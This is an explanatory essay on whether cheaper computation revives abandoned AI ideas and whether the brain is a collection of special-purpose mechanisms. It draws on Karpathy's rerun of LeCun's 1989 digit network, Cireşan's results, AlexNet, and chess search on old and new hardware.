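# Would cheap computation revive old AI ideas, and is the brain a million hacks?

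## Two claims about computation and the brain

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. Researchers described the first ones in the 1940s, and by the late 1980s they could train small networks to do useful things such as reading handwritten digits. Much of the field then preferred other methods. From about 2012, with much the same principle but far faster processors and far larger collections of data, neural networks overtook those methods in one task after another. Today's leading AI systems are all built on them.

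Other ideas that AI researchers abandoned may also have been sound, and failed only because the machines of their day were too slow. We call this the revival claim. How plausible it is depends partly on how the brain works. If the human brain owes its abilities to a few general principles working on a large scale, a few ideas may be enough to build a thinking machine, and some old idea could well be among them. But the brain may instead be "a million hacks", meaning that evolution built it from a very large number of special-purpose mechanisms, each for one kind of task, such as recognising faces or judging distances. A faster computer would not by itself supply any of these mechanisms.

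A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and sends on a number that depends on the sum. Training sets the weights. For each example, the program compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If E is the error and w is one weight, a training step replaces w with w − η·∂E/∂w, where ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Backpropagation finds all these rates together, starting from the error at the output and working back through the network layer by layer. Without it, one would have to nudge each weight separately and rerun the network to measure the change in error, so a single step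 for a million weights would take a million runs.

Even so, training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called computation for short. How much computation a developer can use depends on the speed and price of the hardware and how long they are prepared to wait. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, it grows about a millionfold in ten years. Faster chips account for only part of this growth; developers also buy more chips and run them for longer. Scaling is the usual word for increasing a method's computation, data or number of weights without changing its principle.

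### The revival claim

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, now runs Keen Technologies, a company he set up to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can. In a 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he explained that some work from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s still interested him, because a lot of it had failed "just because they didn't have enough scale". The researchers of that time, he said, were working on "one-megahertz computers, not clusters of GPUs". (GPUs are graphics processors, which carry out very many operations side by side and which now do most of the work of training.)

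Carmack did not say which old ideas he had in mind, but he clearly did not mean all of them. In the same interview he said that the symbolic tradition in AI, whose programs reasoned by manipulating symbols under explicit rules, had led the field astray for decades. The brain, in his opinion, is much more about perception and pattern matching. He also thought that about half a dozen insights were still missing, so he was not claiming that better hardware alone would be enough. He was hopeful because he saw the brain as "a simple program exploited at massive scale", which he inferred from the small share of the genome (the full set of inherited DNA instructions) that can go to describing it. He expected the program for a general intelligence to run to a few tens of thousands of lines, compared with 20 to 30 million, by his figures, for the Chrome web browser.

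The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a stronger version of the argument almost fifty years earlier. His paper *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) compared the processing power of computers with that of nervous systems, and he thought machines had too little. A sceptical reply from the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survives in a file under the initials JMC, presumably those of John McCarthy, who headed Stanford's AI laboratory. Its writer thought the field lacked ideas, and saw no guarantee that the existing ones would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available. That was a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary, which puts his figure at about a million. The writer also suggested that the computers of 1976 could already reach human-level intelligence if somebody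 programmed them well enough.

Moravec (1998) still held his position in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He observed that AI programs tend to improve at the rate researchers get faster hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he responded to colleagues who thought the hardware was already sufficient. He granted that this could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time.

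His observation about the pace of progress is suggestive, but it does not isolate the cause, because researchers with faster machines also try more ideas and find out sooner which are bad. Later events did not fully support either side of the 1976 exchange, since progress required both much faster hardware and at least one idea that most researchers did not yet have. At the growth rate given above, fifteen years are enough for a billionfold increase, and with increases of that order machines did learn to see and use language. But the method that made best use of those increases was the neural network trained by backpropagation, and backpropagation became widely known only in 1986.

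Most AI researchers now know the argument in the form Rich Sutton gave it in his short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Drawing on seventy years of research, he argues that general methods that can use ever more computation have ended up beating methods that rely on researchers' own understanding of the problem. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep benefiting from more computation. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the host Sonya Huang called the essay "the bible of the field". Sutton's lesson is narrower than the revival claim and more useful, because it gives some guidance about which abandoned ideas deserve another try. It implies that old methods of search and learning should come back as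 computation gets cheaper, but that methods that depended on people writing down what they knew should not, even on much faster machines.

Several of the people most closely associated with scaling now say that new ideas are needed again. One is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the transcript as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he says, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His reasons are that the text models learn from is finite and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they carry over much less of what they have learned to new situations. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in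 scale would transform everything. A few days later, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he added that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton, who had joined Carmack at Keen, left in July 2026 with his collaborator Khurram Javed to found Oak Lab. Sutton called current deep learning methods, which use neural networks with many layers, "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". Oak Lab's goal is a program that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. This is consistent with "The Bitter Lesson", because one can believe that general learning methods win in the end and that the present ones waste most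 of their computation.

Keen's most concrete result so far is a robot that plays old video games. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), including Sutton and Carmack, built a machine for under $1,000 that watches a screen through a camera and moves a real joystick. The game keeps running while the machine responds. About 165 milliseconds pass between a signal on the screen and the movement of the stick, which is close to a human reaction time. The learning program practised each of six games for five and a half hours, in at least four separate runs per game, and learned all six. When the team moved programs with six hours of practice to another robot of identical design, performance dropped in every game. In Pong, the paddle repeatedly went the right way but narrowly missed the ball. Performance improved when the program kept learning on the new robot, which the team tried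 with two games.

Javed and colleagues trace the system's image-processing layers to a 1989 paper and its method of learning from rewards over several steps to a 1988 one. The whole system runs on a desktop computer. But other parts date from the 2010s, and nobody had abandoned the old ones, so the robot does not test what Carmack said in 2023. His own account of the open problems suggests that hardware is not the main obstacle. His *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) describe a program that masters one game, spends a long time on others and then returns to the first. It starts again at almost random play, though it relearns the game faster than it first learned it. When a program fails to learn from a single stream of experience the way an animal does, he blames the algorithm. In an announcement on the website of Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, he described AI as having abundant computation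 but being "dominated by fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs".

### The million hacks view

The best-known statement of this view is *The Society of Mind* (1986), by Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to a robot that Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. The robot had a camera and a mechanical hand, and was meant to copy structures made of children's building blocks. Minsky recalled that this took several years and "hundreds of other little programs" besides the obvious ones for moving, seeing and grasping. No single method worked well. The robot could seldom make out an object's shape from the camera image alone, so it also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there.

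Minsky and Papert concluded from this that intelligence has no simple recipe. In the book, a mind consists of "agents", each about as simple as a subroutine in a computer program, and its abilities come from how they work together. One type of agent, the K-line, only switches on a particular set of other agents, typically those that were active when the mind solved an earlier problem. This brings back a useful state of mind when a similar problem comes up. Singh opens with a quotation that puts the number of specialised subsystems in the brain in the "thousands", so even people sympathetic to the idea need not take "a million" literally.

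The robot is good evidence of how hard it was to write a vision program by hand, but weaker evidence about brains. The team's computers were far too slow to learn vision from large numbers of images, so a defender of the revival claim could reply that the hundreds of little programs were a substitute for computation that nobody had in 1970.

Minsky (2005), in *The Emotion Machine*, gives a later example that starts from people instead of robots. It lists the ways a person judges distance. If you know how big a cup is, you can judge its distance by how much of your view it fills. When two objects overlap, the one in front is nearer. Distant things look hazier and finer in texture, and nearer ones seem to move faster. You can also use the difference between the two eyes' images and the focus of each eye's lens. Sometimes you simply remember where you put the thing. Minsky argues that two or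 three of these methods would not be enough, because each fails in its own ways. Focusing helps only at close range, quite a few people cannot compare the images from their two eyes, and there is often no haze to go by. Because people have so many methods to use when one fails, they rarely fall down the stairs.

This is about as persuasive as the case for many mechanisms gets, but it doesn't explain where the mechanisms come from. Minsky's list mixes things people learn, such as the size of a cup, with things they inherit, such as the focusing lens and the pair of eyes. His argument about reliability works equally well for both.

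Evolutionary psychologists strongly favored inheritance over learning. In "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" (1992), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that the mind is not an all-purpose learner that culture fills up. They reasoned that a learner without built-in assumptions would face too many possible interpretations and actions to search through. It would also have no single standard for measuring success, because a good choice of food has little in common with a good choice of mate. Natural selection should therefore have produced many mechanisms, each with the right assumptions for its own problem. A later essay of theirs, which Jacob Cannell quotes in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), describes the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". The examples in that passage range from heart rate regulation, which no one thinks children learn,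 to face recognition, where it is far from clear whether they do.

The psychologist Gary Marcus also thinks the mind has many mechanisms, but he doubts that they suit their tasks as well as Tooby and Cosmides expect. His book *Kluge* (2008) takes its title from engineers' slang for a clumsy solution that works anyway. Evolution modifies what already exists and cannot start again from a clean design, so Marcus expects the mind to contain layers of makeshift solutions. Memory is one of his main examples. A computer finds a stored item by its address, but people rely on cues and context, so they mix up things that resemble each other.

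Robin Hanson, an economist who has long written about AI, extends the idea from brains to intelligence in general. According to a newsletter summary by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, Hanson expects intelligence to be "a bunch of not-very-general tools" that together let us do many things. He thinks that somebody has to find each tool and that most of the value lies in the narrow ones, as with other kinds of tools. He therefore expects AI to advance in many small steps.

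### The general learner view

Cannell wrote his essay to argue that the brain learns all its significant mental procedures, against the view that it is a million hacks. In his account, the brain starts with the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout, and a small library of simple circuits, which he compares to a computer's operating system. Learning happens mainly in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. The cortex has much the same layered structure throughout, though its regions do very different jobs. Cannell takes this uniformity as a sign that the whole cortex uses one general procedure, and he also cites experiments that sent signals from the eye to a part of the cortex that normally handles sound.

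His other main argument comes from AI. Deep learning applies simple, general training procedures on fast hardware. By 2015 it already led on most of the important tests of vision and speech recognition, and it has improved greatly since. This refutes one argument for inborn modules, that no general procedure could learn such things in practice, but it does not show that brains learn them in the same way. Cannell himself notes that researchers had not agreed on how a brain could carry out anything equivalent to backpropagation.

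The disagreement is one of degree. Tooby and Cosmides allow for some learning within their modules, and Cannell allows for some inborn machinery, including a reward system that is "rather complex" and must have at least a simple starting version. How much that starting version contains may matter a good deal. Sutskever, who favors general learning, told Patel about a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he needed hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever took this as a hint that evolution has hardcoded something important into the way people judge whether things are going well. This is one case, recounted from memory, and it concerns what a learner aims at more than what it can learn.

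### How far the claims depend on each other

If the brain relies on a few principles, researchers may have found some or all of them long ago and may have lacked only the hardware to use them. If it relies on a million hacks, somebody must design each one, or a machine must learn or evolve it. A faster computer would run existing hacks faster, but speed by itself wouldn't add new ones.

Each step of this argument can fail. The brain may run on a few principles that nobody has discovered yet. Sutton and Sutskever both place their hopes in general learning, and both say that important ideas are still to come. A machine also doesn't have to work as a brain does. Even if human vision turned out to be a collection of inherited tricks, a program could achieve equally good vision in another way, so the revival claim could still be true.

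Computation can also produce hacks. Sutton makes this point in the closing paragraphs of "The Bitter Lesson", where he describes the contents of minds as hopelessly complex and concludes that researchers should build methods that can find those contents instead of trying to build them in. Someone who accepts this can believe that the finished mind is a million hacks and still expect abandoned ideas about learning or search to work on faster machines. Tooby and Cosmides would object that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the mechanisms. Whether modern computers can do the equivalent in months is a quantitative question that no argument from principle will settle.

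Hanson's views show how loosely the two claims are connected. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 blog post about his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he lists reasons for thinking that powerful insights into the architecture of thought are rare. One is that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". So he believes that intelligence is a large collection of tools and also accepts something close to the revival claim. The two views are compatible if cheaper hardware makes one old tool after another worth using, and no single idea is responsible for intelligence as a whole.

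The two claims are independent, so each needs its own evidence. The cleanest test of an old AI method is to run the original program, with its original training rule and data, using the computation of a later decade, and see whether it now does what its inventors hoped. Past revivals are seldom this clean, because later researchers usually have more data as well as faster machines, and they know techniques that the inventors did not. If the old program succeeds only with those additions, slow computers were at most part of the reason it failed. If it improves with more computation but still performs far worse than other methods given the same amount, there is little reason to revive it.

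The question to ask about any specialised brain mechanism is whether the genome lays it down before experience or learning produces it. Finding the mechanism doesn't settle this, since an adult brain full of specialised regions would still support the general learner view if one procedure had made them all. Cannell grants that the same areas of cortex appear in the same places and do the same things across brains, and that this looks like strong support for inborn modules. But a general learner might well produce the same map each time, because the nerves from the eyes lead to the same part of the cortex in nearly everyone, and people everywhere spend their first months looking at faces and listening to speech. Better evidence comes from cases that separate inheritance from experience, such as newborns, who have seen almost nothing, and people or animals whose brains have received unusual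 sensory input.

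## A digit-reading network of 1989, run again on modern machines

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a nearly ideal test of an old AI method. He rebuilt a neural network from 1989 with the same size, design and number of training examples, and ran it on a laptop to see how much better it would do.

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes the original network, which read single digits from zip codes on envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. The team had 9,298 images of digits, each reduced to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels. They trained the network on 7,291 and kept the other 2,007 for testing.

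Each unit in the first layer of this network takes input from a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels. Sixty-four such units, spread over the whole image, use the same 25 weights, so they all detect the same small feature in different places. The layer has twelve of these groups, each with its own weights, and the next layer combines their results in a similar way. Networks with this design are called convolutional. Because many connections share a weight, the network has 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate numbers to learn.

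The sharing builds in the assumption that a feature useful in one part of an image is probably useful in another. When LeCun and colleagues tried a fully connected network with about the same number of weights, it got 8.1% of the test digits wrong, against 5.0% for the convolutional one. The convolutional network still learned its own first layers, and it did slightly better than the team's previous system, whose first layers people had designed by hand. Training took 23 passes through the examples and three days on a Sun workstation.

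### What the faster machine changed

Karpathy's MacBook Air completed the same 23 passes in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast. The network got 4.09% of the test digits wrong, down from 5.0%, but the laptop probably had nothing to do with this small improvement.

Karpathy believed that the original images were lost, although Stanford still distributes a set of digits with the same split of 7,291 training and 2,007 test images, and describes 2.5% as an excellent error rate on the test images. He used shrunken digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection that became the standard test for digit recognition. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), Census employees and high school students wrote the MNIST digits on forms, which may well make them easier to read than digits from envelopes. Karpathy also had to guess some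 details that the 1989 paper left out, and he used a simpler version of the training rule.

He also gave the old program more training passes and saw no substantial improvement. On an A100, a powerful graphics processor made for data centres, the program ran more slowly than on the laptop, most likely because such a small network cannot keep the chip's many processing units busy. So the revival claim fails for this one program, which had already learned nearly all it could in three days in 1989.

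Karpathy next added newer techniques. The original network was trained to output +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others, and he switched to a measure of error that treats the outputs as probabilities. The network then made no mistakes on its training examples but did no better on new ones. This is overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common. A training rule called Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, helped a little. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, so that the network trained on slightly different versions of them, helped much more. Finally, he added dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the others cannot depend on them, and replaced the function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

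| Version of the network | Training images | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 23 | 4.09% |
| + new measure of error | 7,291 | 23 | 4.38% |
| + Adam | 7,291 | 23 | 3.59% |
| + shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and new units | 7,291 | 80 | 1.59% |
| Rebuilt 1989 network, more data | 50,000 | 100 | 2.74% |
| All new techniques, more data | 50,000 | not given | 1.25% |

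With only 2,007 test digits, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point could be chance, but the overall improvement is too large for that. The new techniques removed about 60% of the errors without enlarging the network. They made training almost four times as long, which on the Sun workstation would have meant nearly 12 days instead of three. LeCun's group could have trained for that long in 1989 if they had known which techniques to try.

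Training on 50,000 images, with none of the new techniques, also cut the error by a third, to 2.74%. This took about thirty times as much training as the original run, so the Sun workstation would have needed about three months. Somebody would also have had to label the extra images.

Adding data removes 1.35 percentage points of error from the old network, but only 0.34 from the one that already has the new techniques, so the credit data deserves depends on when it is added. A fair way to divide the credit, which economists call the Shapley value, is to average over the possible orders. This gives the techniques about 70% of the total improvement and the data about 30%. Hardware gets no credit, but only because Karpathy kept the network small. He thought he would soon have run out of improvements in 1989 without a bigger computer, since further large gains needed a larger network.

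### Why deep networks were hard to train

Larger networks usually have more layers, and for a long time researchers had trouble training these. At each layer on its way back from the output, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the weight of a connection and by the slope of the unit's activation function, the function that turns the unit's sum into its output. In a chain of ten units with sums z₁ to z₁₀, weights w₁ to w₁₀ and activation function f, the signal that reaches the bottom is the signal at the top multiplied by

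w₁f′(z₁) × w₂f′(z₂) × … × w₁₀f′(z₁₀).

A common choice for f was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is never more than 0.25, so if all the weights are 1, each layer reduces the signal to at most a quarter, and ten layers reduce it to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. When a training step changes a weight near the output by 0.01, it changes a similar weight ten layers further down by about 0.00000001. Because of this problem, known as vanishing gradients, the lower layers barely learn, and the upper layers receive whatever the lower ones happen to produce.

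The 1989 network used another function, the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh. Its slope is 1 when the sum is zero but falls to about 0.07 when the sum is 2, so it too can shrink the signal badly. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, avoids this by outputting the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for every positive sum, so ten active units in a row multiply the signal by 1.

The weights remain in the product, so their starting values matter. If they are too small the signal still vanishes, and if they are too large it explodes. A factor of 1.5 per layer, for example, becomes 58 over ten layers. A sum of F independent inputs typically grows with the square root of F, so researchers choose starting weights of about 1/√F to keep signals roughly the same size across layers. LeCun and colleagues already adjusted their starting weights to the number of inputs. Their network had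 only three layers between input and output, too few for vanishing gradients to do much harm, and Karpathy found that ReLUs alone made no substantial difference.

### Plain networks on a graphics processor

Dan Cireşan and his colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA wondered whether deep networks needed a cure for vanishing gradients or just more training. For *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they used ordinary backpropagation to train networks with two to nine layers between input and output. The networks had tanh units and no shared weights, which made them simpler in design than LeCun's. The best had five such layers and 12.1 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous best published result, from a more complicated method, was 0.39%.

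Training this network took 114.5 hours on one graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Without the card it would have taken about six months. When researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier, ordinary processors were at least 20 times slower, so training would have taken about ten years. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

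This is much better evidence for the revival claim than Karpathy's rerun, because the training rule and the type of unit were both old and the labelled images had been available since 1998. But before every pass, the team's program stretched, rotated and bent all 60,000 images, so the network rarely received the same picture twice. The team gave this as the reason a network with 12 million weights did not simply memorise its examples. The distortions also added knowledge of handwriting to the training data, although none was built into the network. Some imitated the uncontrolled movements of hand muscles, and the program rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two are easily confused.

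Together with the 1989 results, this suggests that computation can replace some built-in structure. In 1989 a network without shared weights was clearly worse than one with them. Twenty years later, a far larger network without shared weights could beat the specialised designs, as Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" would lead one to expect, but it needed those artificial examples to do so.

### AlexNet

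Digits are an easy case, and most researchers changed their minds about neural networks only after a contest on ordinary photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how they ran it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Programs trained on more than a million labelled examples, then had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The main measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. An older contest, which had set the standard for such events, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images.

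Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet, and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. With only the contest's images, five networks together had an error of 16.4% and a single network 18.2%, both still far below the runner-up's.

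AlexNet closely resembled LeCun's networks in design, with eight layers of weights and 60 million weights in all. It trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which people normally bought to play video games. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* puts the training at about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. By the same count, the 1989 network took about 6.5 × 10¹⁰, so AlexNet needed ten million times as much computation. The Sun workstation would have taken some 80,000 years to train AlexNet.

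No improvement in technique could have closed a gap that large, so AlexNet was out of reach in 1989. It also needed data that nobody had then. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, built ImageNet, the collection that supplied the contest's images. She planned to hire students to choose and label the images, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. The project took two years instead, because Amazon had opened Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where her team could hire as many people as they needed. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images.

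Data alone was not enough either. The runner-up to AlexNet could train on the same contest images, but its error rate was ten percentage points higher. It used an older approach, in which people design the features to extract from an image and the program learns only how to classify them.

The third ingredient was a set of techniques, several of which Krizhevsky and colleagues tested separately. On a smaller set of images, a network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times as fast as one with tanh units. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. The network overfitted substantially without dropout, and they would have had to make it much smaller without shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Other adjustments each reduced the error by about a percentage point or less.

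Not all of these techniques were new. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) dates rectified linear units (ReLUs) to 1969 and a forerunner of dropout to the 1980s or 1990s. Schmidhuber, who was one of Cireşan's co-authors, acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, since his history gives much space to his own team's work. But if his dates are right, AlexNet revived more than one old idea, and ReLUs had been available for over forty years before they helped to win the contest.

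### Was it only speed?

Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* argues that "raw computing power has caught up with decades-old algorithms." It says that theory had advanced only in small steps since the 1980s, and that faster processors then made larger networks, bigger datasets and more training possible. Understanding AI counters that even with a large enough supercomputer, LeCun would not have had the images to train a network like AlexNet in the early 1990s.

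Both are right about the principle, since backpropagation through a convolutional network was a sound idea in 1989 and did not need replacing. But "failed only because the computers were too slow" is an overstatement. With a faster computer, LeCun's group would still have had only 7,291 images and a network that overfitted them. Cireşan's result comes closest to a success through speed alone, but its artificial examples partly substituted for additional data.

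The contest's later results allow a rough estimate, on a larger scale, of how much each factor contributed to progress. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (AlexNet without the extra images) and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and divided up the progress using the same averaging method as above. They found that better algorithms had been roughly as important as more computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) quotes their wide ranges of 25 to 70% of the improvement for algorithms, 30 to 55% for computation and 10 to 30% for data.

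They estimate that most of the better algorithms worked by reducing the computation needed for a given result, and that this computation halved about every nine months. The uncertainty is again large, from 4 to 25 months. Such an improvement has much the same effect as a faster chip and can help an old method in the same way, but someone has to invent it first.

Faster hardware also helps researchers invent techniques, as Karpathy's running times suggest. The five runs on 7,291 images in the table would have taken the Sun workstation about four weeks, and those are only the runs he reported in full. His laptop needed about a quarter of an hour. He also knew in advance which techniques were likely to work, whereas the people who first developed them had to try many that did not. In 1989 each failed attempt took days. Even in 2012, according to Dive into Deep Learning, training AlexNet on an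 ordinary processor would have taken well over a month. A research group could have waited that long for one network, but hardly for all the trial versions that come before a good one.

Slow machines can also affect what researchers think worth building. LeCun and colleagues mention a speech-recognition network, smaller than theirs, that took 18 days to train on a small supercomputer. Because training took so long, its designer, Waibel, proposed assembling networks from smaller parts and training each part separately. Someone who saw only the resulting design might have concluded that speech recognition requires a collection of specialised modules.

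Some inventions are also of little use until machines can train large networks. Karpathy tried adding a few newer ones to the 1989 network and gained almost nothing. A miniature transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did worse than the old convolutional design at the same size. He observed that several other modern techniques mainly keep the training of very large networks stable. Researchers in 1989 would have had little reason to look for these techniques, and would probably have given up on them after trying them.

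They also had no way of knowing that larger networks would keep improving. Sejnowski (2020), who worked on neural networks with Hinton in the 1980s, makes this point in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*. The computation needed for training grew only in proportion to the number of weights, and performance kept rising as researchers added layers. With many other AI methods, the computation multiplies as the problem grows. If each additional element of a problem doubles the work, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more elements. So whether an abandoned method can benefit from cheap computation depends largely on how fast its computing needs grow, and those of neural networks grew unusually slowly.

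## Chess and Go programs: old search methods on faster hardware

Chess programs use a search method that scales poorly, because the computation multiplies with every move the program looks ahead. The method dates from the 1950s, and on fast enough machines it beat the world champion. It never came close to beating the best players at Go. Sutton cites both games in "The Bitter Lesson" as victories for computation, but only chess is a good example of an old idea that succeeded once hardware was fast enough.

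### How a program searches

To choose a move, a chess program tries each move it could make, then each possible reply, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. The resulting positions form a game tree. If every position offers b moves, looking d moves ahead (counting both sides' moves) leads to b^d positions. Few lines of play reach the end of the game within that depth, so the program scores the last positions by a rule of thumb based mainly on the pieces each side has left. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the move with the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the move with the lowest.

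Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as a full search with less work. Suppose move A guarantees the program a score of at least 3. The program then examines move B and finds a reply that would limit its score to 1. The opponent's other replies can't improve B, so the program drops B without examining them. John McCarthy, the probable sceptic in the 1976 exchange with Moravec, was one of several people who devised this method in the 1950s.

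How much pruning saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. In the worst possible order, it saves nothing. If the program always tried the best move first, it would examine only about b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d. A chess position has about 35 moves, so looking eight moves ahead would take a few million positions instead of two trillion.

Even with perfect pruning, a faster machine searches only slightly deeper. A machine k times as fast can look 2 × ln k / ln b moves further ahead, where b is the number of moves available in a typical position. A thousandfold speed-up adds 3.9 moves in chess and 2.5 in Go, where b is about 250.

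Looking even one move further ahead can make a chess program much stronger. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured this in the late 1970s by having his chess machine, Belle, play against copies of itself that looked one move further. Looking three moves ahead, Belle scored only 4 points out of 20 against a copy that looked four ahead. That is a difference of about 240 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three quarters of the points. People at the time commonly estimated that doubling a program's speed added 100 rating points. Thompson found that the gains shrank once Belle's rating passed about 2000, but he guessed that a program looking 12 or 13 moves ahead would be among the best players in the world.

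### Deep Blue and the programs that followed

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post by the user hippke on the discussion forum LessWrong, the machine had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed only for chess. Accounts of the match usually put its speed at about 200 million positions a second. Its algorithms were simple by today's standards, hippke writes, and its strength came from computing power.

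A principle some forty years old succeeded once machines were fast enough. But chess programmers had never abandoned it, because their programs kept getting stronger. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best programs improved fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump it identifies, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress.

Hippke tested how fast a computer would need to be to play as well as Kasparov with modern software. Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional search programs, played thousands of games against older programs and slowed-down versions of itself. At full speed on a 2019 computer, its rating was about 3400. With roughly 1,500 times less computation, its rating fell to 2850, about Kasparov's level. An Intel 486 processor from 1994 was fast enough for that, so an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the champion three years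 before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. The sceptical reply to Moravec had suggested much the same about human-level intelligence and the computers of 1976.

This experiment put new software on old hardware. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also wanted to see old software run on new hardware, and in 2021 he offered up to $10,000 for such a test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. He suspected that some of the apparent improvement in software is really adaptation to bigger computers. Programmers in 1995 had no reason to prepare for machines a thousand times as fast, so their programs might gain little from running on one. In that case, the value of new software would depend on the speed of the computer used for the comparison.

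In reply, hippke posted *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which compares Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one. With eight times as much, it gained 189 rating points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences because versions of one program play each other. Dividing 189 by each gap, hippke attributed 30 to 50% of the progress to computation and the rest to better algorithms.

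That overstates hardware's contribution. Both gaps compare the two versions at equal speed, so they come entirely from software progress. The 189 points from faster machines are additional. If the two gains are added, hardware accounts for between 23 and 33% of the total.

In the comments on *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke describes a longer comparison that gives a similar figure. Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on a rented modern server, drawing 18 and losing the rest. This implies a gap of about 941 points, give or take 63.

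| Program | Machine | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 90 MHz Pentium, mid-1990s | 2415 |
| Rebel 6 | Server, 2021 | about 2690 |
| Stockfish 8 | 486 PC, 1994 (simulated) | about 2850 |
| Stockfish 8 | Desktop PC, 2019 | about 3400 |
| Stockfish 13 | Server, 2021 | about 3630 |

Modern hardware gave Rebel only 274 (23%) of the 1,215 points between the first row and the last. Stockfish 8 gained about twice as many points from faster machines. Its speed increase was larger and the playing conditions differed, but the figures fit Christiano's suspicion that old programs cannot make full use of new computers.

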